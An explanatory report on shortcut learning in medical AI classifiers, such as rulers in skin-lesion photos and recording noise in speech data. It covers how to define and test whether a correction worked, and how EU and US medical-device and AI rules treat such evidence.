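# Whether detection metrics can show that a model has been corrected for a spurious feature

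## Spurious features and what it means to correct a model for one

Developers train a machine-learning classifier on examples, such as images, recordings or patient records, each paired with the right answer (the label). Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, but does not restrict it to the evidence a human expert would use. The model can lower its training error by using any pattern that correlates with the label, including patterns that entered the data by accident. A spurious feature is a pattern that correlates with the label in the data but is not a valid basis for the decision. A model that uses one takes a shortcut. A spurious feature is an artifact if it is a trace of how people collected the data, such as a ruler in the picture, a timestamp or the brightness of a particular scanner.

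The problem is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, recount how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst traced the horse's answers to slight, unintended changes in its handler's posture and expression. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans could not answer when he could not see a human face. This is a strong test because it removes only the cue and keeps the horse and the task the same.

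Developers have many methods for finding spurious features in a model or its data, and most of them return a number. This detection score indicates how well the method has found a feature, or how much the model appears to attend to it. To correct a model for a spurious feature, developers change the data, the training or the finished model so that the model stops using the feature. They often then offer a new score of the same kind as proof that the correction worked. An assessor judging that proof first needs to know what it is supposed to prove.

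### Three cases

The best-known modern case concerns photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers that both scored well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image as statistics. The paper's heatmaps divide a model's output among the input pixels, so that the shares add up to the output. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but in some pictures the Fisher-vector model's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where the photograph carried a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the images came from an automatic crawl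 of the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often bore a copyright watermark.

The tag also helped on the benchmark's test images, so test accuracy did not reveal the Fisher-vector model's reliance on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this reliance by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the model's score for "horse" fell markedly, while the neural network's score hardly moved. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The neural network used a different shortcut for aeroplanes, the padding that software adds at the borders to make pictures square. The team missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye, and found it only by clustering the heatmaps automatically.

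Early in the pandemic, several groups published models that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model from the same kind of data. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Every systematic difference between the two sources therefore coincided with the diagnosis. The model lost half of its predictive performance on radiographs from a Spanish hospital system. The researchers then swapped the laterality markers, which label the left or right side of a radiograph. Markers in the style common among the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and markers in the other style lowered them. Both effects were larger than those of swapping random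 patches of the same size.

The third case is *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used the Pitt corpus, in which people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls describe a picture. They removed the speech, joined the silences together and trained a classifier on the result. It distinguished patients from controls with 98.9% accuracy, slightly above the 97.2% from the original recordings. Silences from a comparable Mandarin dataset gave 57.3%, which the researchers regarded as close to guessing. They concluded that background noise and other recording conditions differed between the two groups in the Pitt corpus.

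In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) followed up on the finding by auditing five other clinical speech collections. Classifiers often did as well on silence alone as on the full recordings, but not in every case. On a set of recordings of people with and without dysarthria, a motor speech disorder, one kind of classifier had an F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on full audio. On one of the two Parkinson's sets, the same kind of classifier scored 0.46 on silence and 0.74 on full audio. Jouaiti and Ma note that their tests show that predictive information exists outside the speech, but not that all of a model's performance comes from there.

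That caution reflects a difference between the cases. With the horses and the radiographs, researchers altered the suspect feature and watched the output of one fixed model. The silence test trains a new model on silence, so it shows that the shortcut is available in the data, but not whether a model trained on full recordings uses it. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing that in another experiment. They trained a model on only the participants' voices, then gave it only the interviewer's voice. It still identified the participant's diagnosis correctly 83.1% of the time.

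### A ruler beside a mole

A classifier for photographs of skin lesions might treat a ruler as a sign of melanoma. Dermatologists often put a ruler or scale bar in the frame to record size. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found ruler marks in 3,445 of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, or about one in seven. Many such classifiers are trained on this large public collection. If clinicians use rulers more often when a lesion worries them, rulers will be more common beside melanomas, and a model can improve its accuracy by using them.

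The example has a real counterpart. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a melanoma classifier already on the market. They digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), creating six sets with bars to compare with the set without. The classifier's specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly classified as benign, was 87.9% without a bar but fell to between 0% and 43.9% with four of the six bars. Its sensitivity, the share of melanomas it caught, did not change significantly, though 23 melanomas are too few to exclude a moderate change.

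Surgical ink had a similar effect in an earlier study of 130 lesions, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). The specificity of a classifier approved for the European market dropped from 84.1% to 45.8% when the skin had pen marks.

### Four claims about the ruler

People who say that a model "has a ruler problem" may mean any of four things.

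1. Correlation: in the training data, rulers appear more often beside melanomas than beside benign moles.
2. Encoding: someone can read the ruler's presence from the model's activations, the numbers that it computes between input and output.
3. Reliance: the model's output changes when someone adds or removes the ruler and everything else in the picture stays the same.
4. Harm: because of that change, patients get worse decisions.

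Each of these can be true while the next is false.

The simplest case to arrange is one where a feature correlates with the diagnosis but the model doesn't encode it. If software crops every photograph tightly around the lesion before the model receives it, rulers may still be unevenly distributed across diagnoses in the archive, but no trace of them reaches the activations. Evidence of a correlation in the data therefore doesn't show that the model encodes the feature. *CAMEO* (2026), a framework for skin diagnosis, cites a finding by Bissoto and colleagues that classifiers stayed accurate on two collections after the researchers removed the lesion from the images. Like the silence test, this shows that the surroundings predict the diagnosis. It doesn't show whether a particular model uses the ruler, the ink, the hair or none of them when the lesion is in full view.

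A model can encode a spurious feature without relying on it. Image classifiers commonly start from a network already trained on everyday photographs, and such a network responds to straight edges and tick marks whether or not they matter for skin cancer. A probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a feature from a model's activations, may therefore detect rulers almost perfectly. But the model's score comes from its last layer, which usually multiplies the activations h by a set of weights w and adds a constant. If a ruler shifts the activations from h to h + d, the score changes by w·d. When w·d is zero, the ruler doesn't affect the score, even if d is distinct enough for a probe to recognise.

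A model can rely on a spurious feature without causing harm. For example, if a clinic refers patients when the model's probability of melanoma exceeds 0.5, a ruler that raises a mole's probability from 0.05 to 0.08 changes the output but not the decision to refer. If the ruler's effect were larger, the model would do harm, mostly through false alarms and needless excisions if Winkler and colleagues' results are a guide. Even then, this wouldn't matter in a clinic whose photographs never include rulers. Harm depends on the threshold, the patients and local practice, so the same reliance can be tolerable at one site and dangerous at another.

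An outsider can test whether a model relies on a feature without access to its training data. The training data of the classifier that Winkler and colleagues tested are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can say how often rulers accompanied melanomas in them. The ink study could only suggest that a surplus of pen marks among melanoma images "may have induced" the association. Some of the bars may even have affected the classifier simply because its training images rarely contained anything like them. None of this affects the result, because the classifier gave different answers for images of the same lesions that differed only in the bars.

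### What a corrected model is

Correction aims at reliance, so the definition of success should be about reliance too. In its strict form, a model f is corrected for a feature if

f(x with feature) = f(x without feature)

for every case x within the model's intended use, where the two versions of x differ in the feature alone. A photograph of a mole must get the same melanoma probability with a ruler and without it.

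Hardly any trained network will satisfy this to the last decimal. A model that returns 0.1 for every patient satisfies it perfectly. The equation is too demanding in one respect and says nothing in another, which is why a usable definition has two parts. The average effect of the feature has to lie below a stated margin,

average of |f(x with feature) − f(x without feature)| < δ,

and the model has to keep its valid performance, meaning that its accuracy on cases without the feature falls by no more than a stated amount. The number δ is the equivalence margin, the largest remaining effect that the parties accept as harmless. They have to fix it before the test, since anyone can find a margin that a known result will meet. The second condition guards against collateral damage, the loss of valid features when a correction removes a spurious one.

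Taking the absolute value of each difference keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. Without it, a ruler that raised half of the probabilities by 0.2 and lowered the other half by 0.2 would have an average effect of zero. Even with it, an average of 0.01 could mean a shift of 0.01 for everyone or a complete reversal for one patient in a hundred. It therefore makes sense to set a margin for the flip rate as well, which is the share of pairs for which the model's decision changes. In the scale-bar study, even the mildest of the four harmful scale bars must have flipped the decision for at least 47 of the 107 benign moles, or 44%.

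Some familiar measures, such as the AUC, are poor candidates for the margin. The AUC, which medical papers often report, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen benign mole. If a ruler adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUC among pictures with rulers don't change, however many moles cross the referral threshold. The ink study came close to this pattern. Specificity fell by 38 percentage points, but the AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922.

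A claim that a model has been corrected must also specify the feature precisely. Winkler and colleagues tested six different scale bars as rulers and report a loss of specificity for only four. A developer who had tested with one of the other two would have seen little sign of a problem. A model may also meet the definition of corrected for rulers and still rely on ink or dark image corners.

### How corrections work

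The common methods intervene at different points, from the data to the finished model.

- Cleaning or rebalancing the data: developers delete the artifact from the training examples, or resample and reweight the examples until the feature no longer goes together with the label. When Liu and colleagues reduced the noise and evened out the volume in the Pitt recordings, accuracy on silence fell from 98.9% to 63.1%, and accuracy on the original recordings from 97.2% to a more believable 82%.
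- Penalising explanations or gradients: during training, developers add a penalty whenever a heatmap, or the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, assigns importance to a region that they have marked as irrelevant.
- Projecting a direction out of the activations: developers estimate a direction in activation space that represents the feature, known as a concept activation vector (CAV), and subtract from every activation its component along that direction.
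- Adversarial training: a second classifier learns to predict the feature from the activations while the main network learns to make that prediction fail. In the variant with gradient reversal, the second classifier's training signal changes sign before it reaches the main network, which then unlearns what the second classifier needs.
- Retraining the last layer: developers freeze the rest of the network and fit the final layer again on a smaller set in which feature and label are unrelated.

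These methods address different claims among the four. Cleaning and rebalancing break the correlation. Projection and adversarial training try to remove the encoding. Retraining the last layer leaves the encoding in place and changes the weights that turn it into reliance, while an explanation penalty acts on an estimate of reliance. A method can therefore achieve its immediate aim and still leave the model reliant on the feature.

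In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) deliberately skewed a training set by removing benign lesions with rulers and duplicating melanomas with rulers. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.999 on plain images and 0.831 on the same lesions with rulers laid over them. Their best variant of adversarial training on the ruler raised the AUC on ruler images to 0.958, recovering about three quarters of the loss, and left the AUC on plain images unchanged. They call the technique imperfect because rulers still hurt performance. Whether the model counts as corrected depends on how large a remaining drop is acceptable, and they did not set a threshold.

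Cleaning has a different weakness because it removes only what the developers thought of. On the dysarthria recordings, Jouaiti and Ma found that the most important inputs were all related to loudness, which a microphone's position can easily affect. After they evened out the loudness, a classifier that received only the silences still scored 0.92, even though the importance ranking seemed to have improved, with other, more speech-like inputs at the top.

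Developers can also edit the explanation without changing the model. The heatmaps in *CAMEO* kept highlighting a ruler in the upper right corner of skin images because the mapping method responds strongly to sharp edges. *CAMEO* therefore set the heatmap to zero in that corner before deriving a lesion mask from it. This was a reasonable way to get a clean mask, which was the purpose, but a score computed from the edited map would improve even though the classifier had not changed.

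### Features that resist the label

Almost nobody would defend the ruler as evidence of cancer, but for other features, whether a model should use them depends on the task. A pacemaker, for example, is plainly visible on a chest radiograph and shows that the patient has a heart condition serious enough to need one. A model at any hospital can reasonably use it to estimate the risk of heart failure, but not to detect pneumonia, even if patients with pacemakers happened to have more pneumonia in the training data. If the heart-failure model is meant to find people whom no doctor has diagnosed yet, the pacemaker is still true evidence, but it identifies patients who already have a diagnosis.

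Sex is an even harder case. DeGrave and colleagues found that neural networks could predict a patient's sex from a radiograph, even at new hospitals. If men and women in the data test positive for COVID-19 at different rates, a model can gain accuracy by using sex without detecting any disease in the lungs. If the same difference exists at another hospital, the model keeps that gain there, and testing at that hospital will not reveal its reliance on sex. The researchers conclude that external testing alone may be insufficient to identify a model that behaves poorly.

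But sex also affects the anatomy of the chest. Breast tissue casts a shadow on the film, and heart and lung size typically differs between the sexes, so a model that had lost all information about sex could be worse at telling a normal chest from a diseased one. The strict definition is little help here, because no radiograph exists of the same patient with the other sex, and an artificial one would also change much of the anatomy. Someone has to decide which of those changes count as part of the feature and which count as "everything else".

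Even the ruler carries some relevant information, because it shows scale and dermatologists consider a lesion's diameter. A model that used the tick marks to measure the mole would be using the ruler legitimately but would still violate the equation. The commercial classifier was evidently not doing this, since measurement would not turn all 107 benign moles into suspected melanomas. But a developer who wants invariance to rulers should know that it also rules out measurement, and should say in advance which uses of the feature are invalid for the task. The training data cannot supply that judgement, which comes from the product's intended use and from people who know the medicine. An assessor is entitled to dispute it.

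## What regulators and notified bodies ask for today

In the European Union, the law on medical devices currently gives assessors the legal basis for demanding better evidence when they doubt a developer's proof. The AI Act will add to that basis in August 2028, unless legislators first exempt medical devices from most of the Act. Both laws require manufacturers to control risks and test their products, and the AI Act also requires them to look for bias and mitigate it. But neither law prescribes a test of whether a model still relies on a spurious feature, or limits how much effect the feature may still have.

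A developer can therefore search the data carefully, use a recognised method to reduce bias, such as the adversarial training that Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried, and sell a model whose predictions still depend on rulers in the images.

### Medical device law

The main law in force is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so its manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess products before sale.

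Annex I of the MDR contains the safety and performance requirements, and its section 17 covers software. Manufacturers must design software to perform repeatably and reliably in line with its intended use, and develop it according to the state of the art, including risk management, verification and validation. Section 17 doesn't mention bias, training data or explanations of a model's output.

The general requirements at the start of Annex I still apply to a shortcut. Manufacturers must identify foreseeable hazards, reduce risks as far as possible and show that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits. If a manufacturer knows that rulers make its classifier report melanoma, it must treat that as a hazard and check that its remedy works. But the MDR does not direct anyone to look for such a feature. A manufacturer that has never considered rulers can present good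 accuracy on clinical photographs as evidence of performance, even if those photographs contain the same artifact as the training data.

Section 4.3 of Annex IX of the MDR allows a notified body to require further tests or evidence when it assesses a device's technical documentation. The MDR has no provision specifically on access to training data or a trained model, so the notified body has to justify a request for either as part of the evidence it needs. For class IIa devices, it assesses the documentation of at least one representative device in each category, and for most class IIb devices, at least one in each generic group. A skin-lesion classifier in class IIa may therefore receive its certificate without a detailed review of its own test results.

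### Bias in the AI Act

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the AI Act, is more explicit. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, if the MDR requires a third party to assess the device. This covers melanoma classifiers in class IIa or above. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that places it on the market, which for a medical device is normally the manufacturer.

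Article 10 of the EU AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets requirements for data. Under paragraph 2(f), providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Under point (g), they must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they identify. Under point (h), they must also identify gaps and shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them.

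The Act does not define bias, but its wording covers more than unequal treatment of groups of people, the usual subject of public debate. The needless excisions that a ruler can cause affect health whatever group the patient belongs to, so a provider that examines its data only by sex, age and skin tone may not have met the duty. An assessor has good grounds to treat artifacts as part of the examination under point (f), although the Act doesn't name them.

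van Bekkum (2024), a legal scholar, reads these points as a new obligation on providers to remove bias from their systems. Even on that reading, what the provider owes is "appropriate measures". To mitigate a bias is to reduce it, and Article 10 contains no figure for how far, or test for whether the provider has succeeded.

Article 10 also focuses on the data. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu calls for attention to "possible biases in the data sets". Recitals explain an EU law, and courts use them to interpret its binding articles. Of the four claims about the ruler, Article 10 mainly addresses the one about correlation. A provider could balance the number of rulers across diagnoses, document the result and have a strong case that it complies with Article 10, without testing whether the trained model's output still changes when a ruler appears.

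### Testing the finished system

Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act apply to the system as a whole, so they are more useful for judging a correction. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in the environment where they operate. A ruler that appears in some photographs and not in others is arguably such an inconsistency. The requirement concerns how the product behaves, so a provider cannot meet it by showing effort alone. But Article 15 sets no minimum level. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Benchmarks and measurement methods are left to later work, which the European Commission is supposed to encourage.

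Article 9 comes closest to requiring proof that a correction worked. Providers must identify the system's known and reasonably foreseeable risks, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system before sale, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to its intended purpose. If a provider's risk file lists the ruler as a hazard and retraining as the remedy, the provider should be able to show that it tested the retrained model against a threshold it set beforehand.

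The provider still chooses the metric. Suppose it decides in advance that a probe may identify rulers from the model's activations at most 60% of the time, and the corrected model passes. This is a prior metric with a threshold, but it measures whether the model encodes rulers. An assessor who wants evidence of whether the model relies on them can object that the metric isn't appropriate to the intended purpose, which is to classify lesions correctly in photographs with and without rulers.

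Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, supports this objection. Providers must explain why their performance metrics are appropriate for the particular system. They must also describe where the data came from, how they cleaned and labelled it, what validation and test data they used, and how they measured accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. The file must include test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. An assessor can compare these dates with the date of the test plan to see whether the provider set its threshold before it knew the result.

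Smaller companies may provide less detail. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It extends the option of submitting the Annex IV information on a simplified form to "small mid-caps", companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized enterprises. Notified bodies must accept the form but can ask for more evidence where it leaves a question unanswered.

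The Omnibus's new Article 4a also allows providers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, they must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once "the bias has been corrected" or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The Act doesn't explain how a provider establishes that a bias has been corrected. A provider that relies on a falling detection score could delete the data too early, and an assessor couldn't then repeat the analysis on the same cases.

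### What a notified body can demand under the AI Act

For medical devices, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements within the MDR procedure, so there is one assessment. Under Article 43(3), as the Omnibus amended it, several parts of Annex VII of the AI Act apply to that assessment. They give the notified body more specific powers than the MDR does:

- Data (point 4.3): where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary by remote connection.
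- Tests (point 4.4): it may require the provider to supply further evidence or carry out further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
- The model (point 4.5): it gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity and it makes a reasoned request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets continue to apply.
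- Retraining (point 4.6, fifth paragraph): if the system fails the requirements on training data, the provider must retrain it before applying for a new assessment.

These powers make it easier for a notified body to test whether a model relies on a spurious feature than to check a detection metric. Winkler and colleagues' study of a commercial classifier showed that comparing a model's answers to the same lesion with and without a ruler requires photographs and a working copy of the product. The notified body can order that comparison under point 4.4 or do it itself. To check a probe's accuracy or a concept activation vector, it needs the model's internal activations. If the provider will not supply them voluntarily, the notified body may have to meet the strict conditions of point 4.5 to get them. A provider that offers only such scores as proof is therefore giving the notified body evidence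 that is harder to reproduce.

The retraining rule could affect which correction a provider chooses. Subtracting a ruler direction from a finished model's activations does not change the training data. If the notified body decides that those data do not meet Article 10, the provider will still have to retrain the model.

Article 43(3) also applies the parts of Annex VII on the provider's quality management system and its surveillance. A notified body can therefore ask how the provider searches for shortcuts in general, who decides that a correction has succeeded and what happens when a user reports a new artifact. A sound procedure is useful but can't replace results for the model under assessment.

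### Which dates apply to medical devices

The original AI Act set earlier dates for the high-risk requirements. The Omnibus postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I, which include the MDR.

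A medical device assessed under the MDR therefore normally falls under the August 2028 date. Some software could belong to both groups, since Annex III also covers systems for triaging emergency patients. Under the Omnibus, such software follows the MDR's assessment procedure, but it is less clear which date applies. A manufacturer of triage software would be unwise to assume that it has until August 2028.

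A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the AI Act's requirements start to apply can also keep selling that model without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. If the manufacturer later discovers that a classifier relies on rulers, the old version can stay outside the Act, while a retrained version may have to comply in full. The MDR's duty to reduce risks applies to both versions, so the manufacturer can't leave a dangerous shortcut in place, but the exemption gives it an incentive to choose a small technical patch over a thorough correction.

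During a transitional period, notified bodies that already assess medical devices may also check the AI Act's requirements, if their existing designation shows that they meet certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus introduces codes that specify which systems each body may assess. For a skin-lesion classifier, the relevant codes would be AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for machine-learning systems that process images and video. A body assessing speech software would need the code for signal and audio data instead of AIH 0204.

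Before the requirements apply, the Commission may also limit individual ones, including those in Articles 9 to 15, where product laws such as the MDR already give equivalent protection. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Since section 17 of the MDR doesn't mention bias, it would be hard to argue that it is equivalent to Article 10 on that subject. The two laws' general risk rules are much more alike.

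### The proposal to move medical devices

A separate reform, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025 to simplify the rules on medical devices, could have a larger effect. An evaluation of the existing rules had found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). The reform would also amend the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act, according to the title of the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Commission, 2025).

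The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A of that list, which currently include medical devices. Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to products in Section B, and Articles 9, 10 and 15 aren't among them. The Commission wants to move medical devices from Section A to Section B. An assessor would then lose the direct duty to examine data for bias, the rule that thresholds be fixed in advance and the access rights in Annex VII, unless new rules under the MDR restored them.

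The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, opposed the move in September 2026. In its press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, it pointed out that Parliament and the member states had agreed only in May to keep medical devices fully within the AI Act, and warned that nobody knew how far the Commission would reintroduce the requirements by delegated act. The association's members earn money from testing, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its account of the legal effect is consistent with the wording of the AI Act.

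Machinery is a precedent: the Omnibus moved it to Section B while obliging the Commission to write corresponding requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028, with a consistent level of protection. The final text will determine whether medical devices get an equally firm guarantee.

Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. According to the Romanian news site caleaeuropeana.ro (*PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*), the committee supports removing duplicate requirements in the AI Act and the MDR, and wants the Commission to propose rules for AI-based devices through delegated acts. The full Parliament was due to vote at its 14 to 17 December session, after which it could start negotiations with the member states. Until they agree and a new law takes effect, medical devices remain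 in Section A and the August 2028 date does not change.

Two of the committee's other proposals could affect corrected models. The committee wants certain updates to no longer require a complete new conformity assessment, and it wants notified bodies to rely more on earlier assessments instead of asking for new documentation. Both changes would save work when an update is trivial. But a correction changes how the model reaches its decisions, so earlier results are poor evidence of how the new version behaves. The proposals' effect on corrected models will depend largely on which updates qualify.

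Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that Parliament's draft report would revise the proposed rules for classifying software. Classification matters because most class I devices do not need a notified body, but the firm does not expect the draft to make many more software products eligible for class I.

### Guidance and questionnaires in Europe

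In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities for medical devices cooperate, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, its counterpart for the AI Act, published joint guidance on how the laws fit together. The guidance, MDCG 2025-6, treats the laws as complementary and allows a manufacturer to keep a single set of technical documentation for both. It is not binding, and it predates the Omnibus, so its dates and its description of the assessment procedure need checking against the amended Act. It helps manufacturers find their duties on bias but sets no threshold for meeting them.

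In November 2024, Team-NB, a European association of notified bodies for medical devices, published a questionnaire setting out what notified bodies intend to ask about AI. It builds on earlier work by German notified bodies and covers a product from data collection and model development to monitoring after sale. It includes bias, which makes the subject harder for a manufacturer to ignore. Yet a manufacturer can answer a question about bias by describing a method, and a question about explainability by supplying heatmaps. The notified body has to ask separately what happened to the model's output after the correction.

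### The United States and international principles

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 on what manufacturers should submit for device software that uses AI. It describes bias as a tendency to produce systematically incorrect results, which covers shortcuts. It recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected their data and how well the data represent the intended patients, validate the device on independent data, and report results for relevant subgroups. If a manufacturer reports results separately for photographs with and without rulers, heavy reliance on the rulers should show up. But the guidance doesn't define a general test for spurious features or a maximum acceptable effect, and its recommendations aren't binding.

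The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalized in December 2024, is more relevant to judging a correction. It lets a manufacturer obtain approval in advance for specified changes to a model. The plan must describe how the manufacturer will retrain and evaluate the model, including the acceptance criteria for the new version. A manufacturer could include a criterion for reliance on rulers. If the plan's criteria cover only sensitivity and specificity on ordinary test images, a model could pass while still relying on rulers.

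The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) issued its own version in January 2025. Under the 2021 principles, developers should keep training and test data independent and consider how patients, data acquisition methods and sites might link them. They should also account for potential confounding factors when they plan tests. This is good advice, but it will not expose a shortcut that works equally well at every test site. The principles also don't set a score that a model must reach to pass.

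### Standards

Standards usually supply the technical detail that legislation leaves out. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. If such a standard included a clear test of whether bias has been removed, notified bodies would therefore give that test great weight.

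The international document closest to the subject is ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, which covers the treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression. It describes measures developers can take at different stages of a system's life. It is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and it does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A developer can use it to choose and document a correction, but it sets no universal limit on the effect that may remain.

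The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have been drafting their own standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to support the AI Act. The prefix "prEN" means it is still a draft, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus gives the delay in preparing standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. It also requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and the law governing their products, which could eventually lead to more specific standards for medical devices.

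A standard could require every manufacturer to set a margin before testing and justify it, though it could not sensibly fix one margin for every spurious feature, because harm varies with the setting. For now, a notified body has to get manufacturers to commit to a margin case by case, using its general powers to ask for further evidence and tests.

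## What each detection score measures

Neither EU law nor any standard prescribes a test for reliance, so manufacturers choose which detection scores to put in their technical documentation. Research on medical images repeatedly uses five kinds. An assessor needs to know whether each score is evidence that the model encodes the ruler or that the model's output depends on the ruler.

| Score | Question it answers | Claim it bears on |
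|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Can a small classifier read the feature from the activations? | Encoding |
| CAV bias score and its AUROC | Do images with the feature lie further along one direction in activation space? | Encoding |
| Attribution share and overlap | How much of a heatmap falls on the artifact? | Reliance, if the heatmap explains the diagnosis |
| Clusters of explanations (SpRAy) | Do some cases share an unusual heatmap? | Suspected reliance |
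| TCAV score | In what share of cases does a small step along the CAV raise the output? | Reliance, estimated |

None of these scores directly measures whether rulers correlate with melanoma in the data. To measure that, developers count how many images with each diagnosis contain rulers, or train a separate model on images with the lesion removed, much as Liu and colleagues trained one on silence.

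### Probe accuracy

To compute this score, a developer runs labelled photographs through the model and records the activations a(x) that each photograph x produces at one layer. The developer uses some of these activations to train the probe g, which predicts whether a ruler is present (t = 1) or absent (t = 0), and the rest to test it:

probe accuracy = share of test photographs for which g(a(x)) = t.

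High accuracy means that a simple classifier can detect the ruler from that layer's activations, but it doesn't show what the later layers do with them.

Probe accuracy needs a baseline even when it is used only as evidence that the model encodes a feature. In ISIC 2019, where about one photograph in seven has ruler marks, a probe that always predicted "no ruler" would be right 86% of the time. Accuracy can also be high because the model encodes the diagnosis. Suppose a test set has as many melanomas as moles, and rulers appear beside 80% of the melanomas and 10% of the moles. If the model encoded the diagnosis perfectly and the ruler not at all, a probe could still reach 85% by predicting "ruler" for every melanoma and "no ruler" for every mole.

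Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, a preprint about a software toolkit for finding shortcuts, exclude this case by definition. They look for

I(E; A | Y) > 0,

where E stands for the activations, A for the suspect attribute and Y for the diagnosis. The mutual information I is zero if, among cases with the same diagnosis, the activations carry no information about the attribute. A developer can approximate this by testing the probe separately on melanomas and on moles.

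Low probe accuracy is weaker evidence that the model doesn't encode the ruler than high accuracy is that it does. The model may encode the ruler at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't separate, or the developer may have trained the probe on too few examples.

### The CAV bias score

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, used concept activation vectors to find images with artifacts in collections of skin photographs, endoscopy images and chest radiographs. They recorded the activations for images with and without an artifact, keeping only the strongest response of each channel anywhere in the image. They then trained a linear classifier, a support vector machine, to separate the two groups. Its weight vector h, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups, is the CAV. The bias score of a new image is the projection of its activations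 on that vector:

s(x) = h · a(x).

The score has no natural scale, so developers judge it by how well it ranks images. The usual measure is the AUROC, or AUC, which here measures how well the score separates images with the artifact from images without it, rather than melanomas from moles. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. An assessor should check whether a high value in a results table refers to artifact detection or diagnosis, because a model can diagnose badly even if it perfectly separates images with rulers from images without them.

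A CAV from a support vector machine is a linear probe without the cut-off that turns its score into a yes or no. Probe accuracy and CAV AUROC for the same layer are therefore largely the same evidence that the layer encodes the feature.

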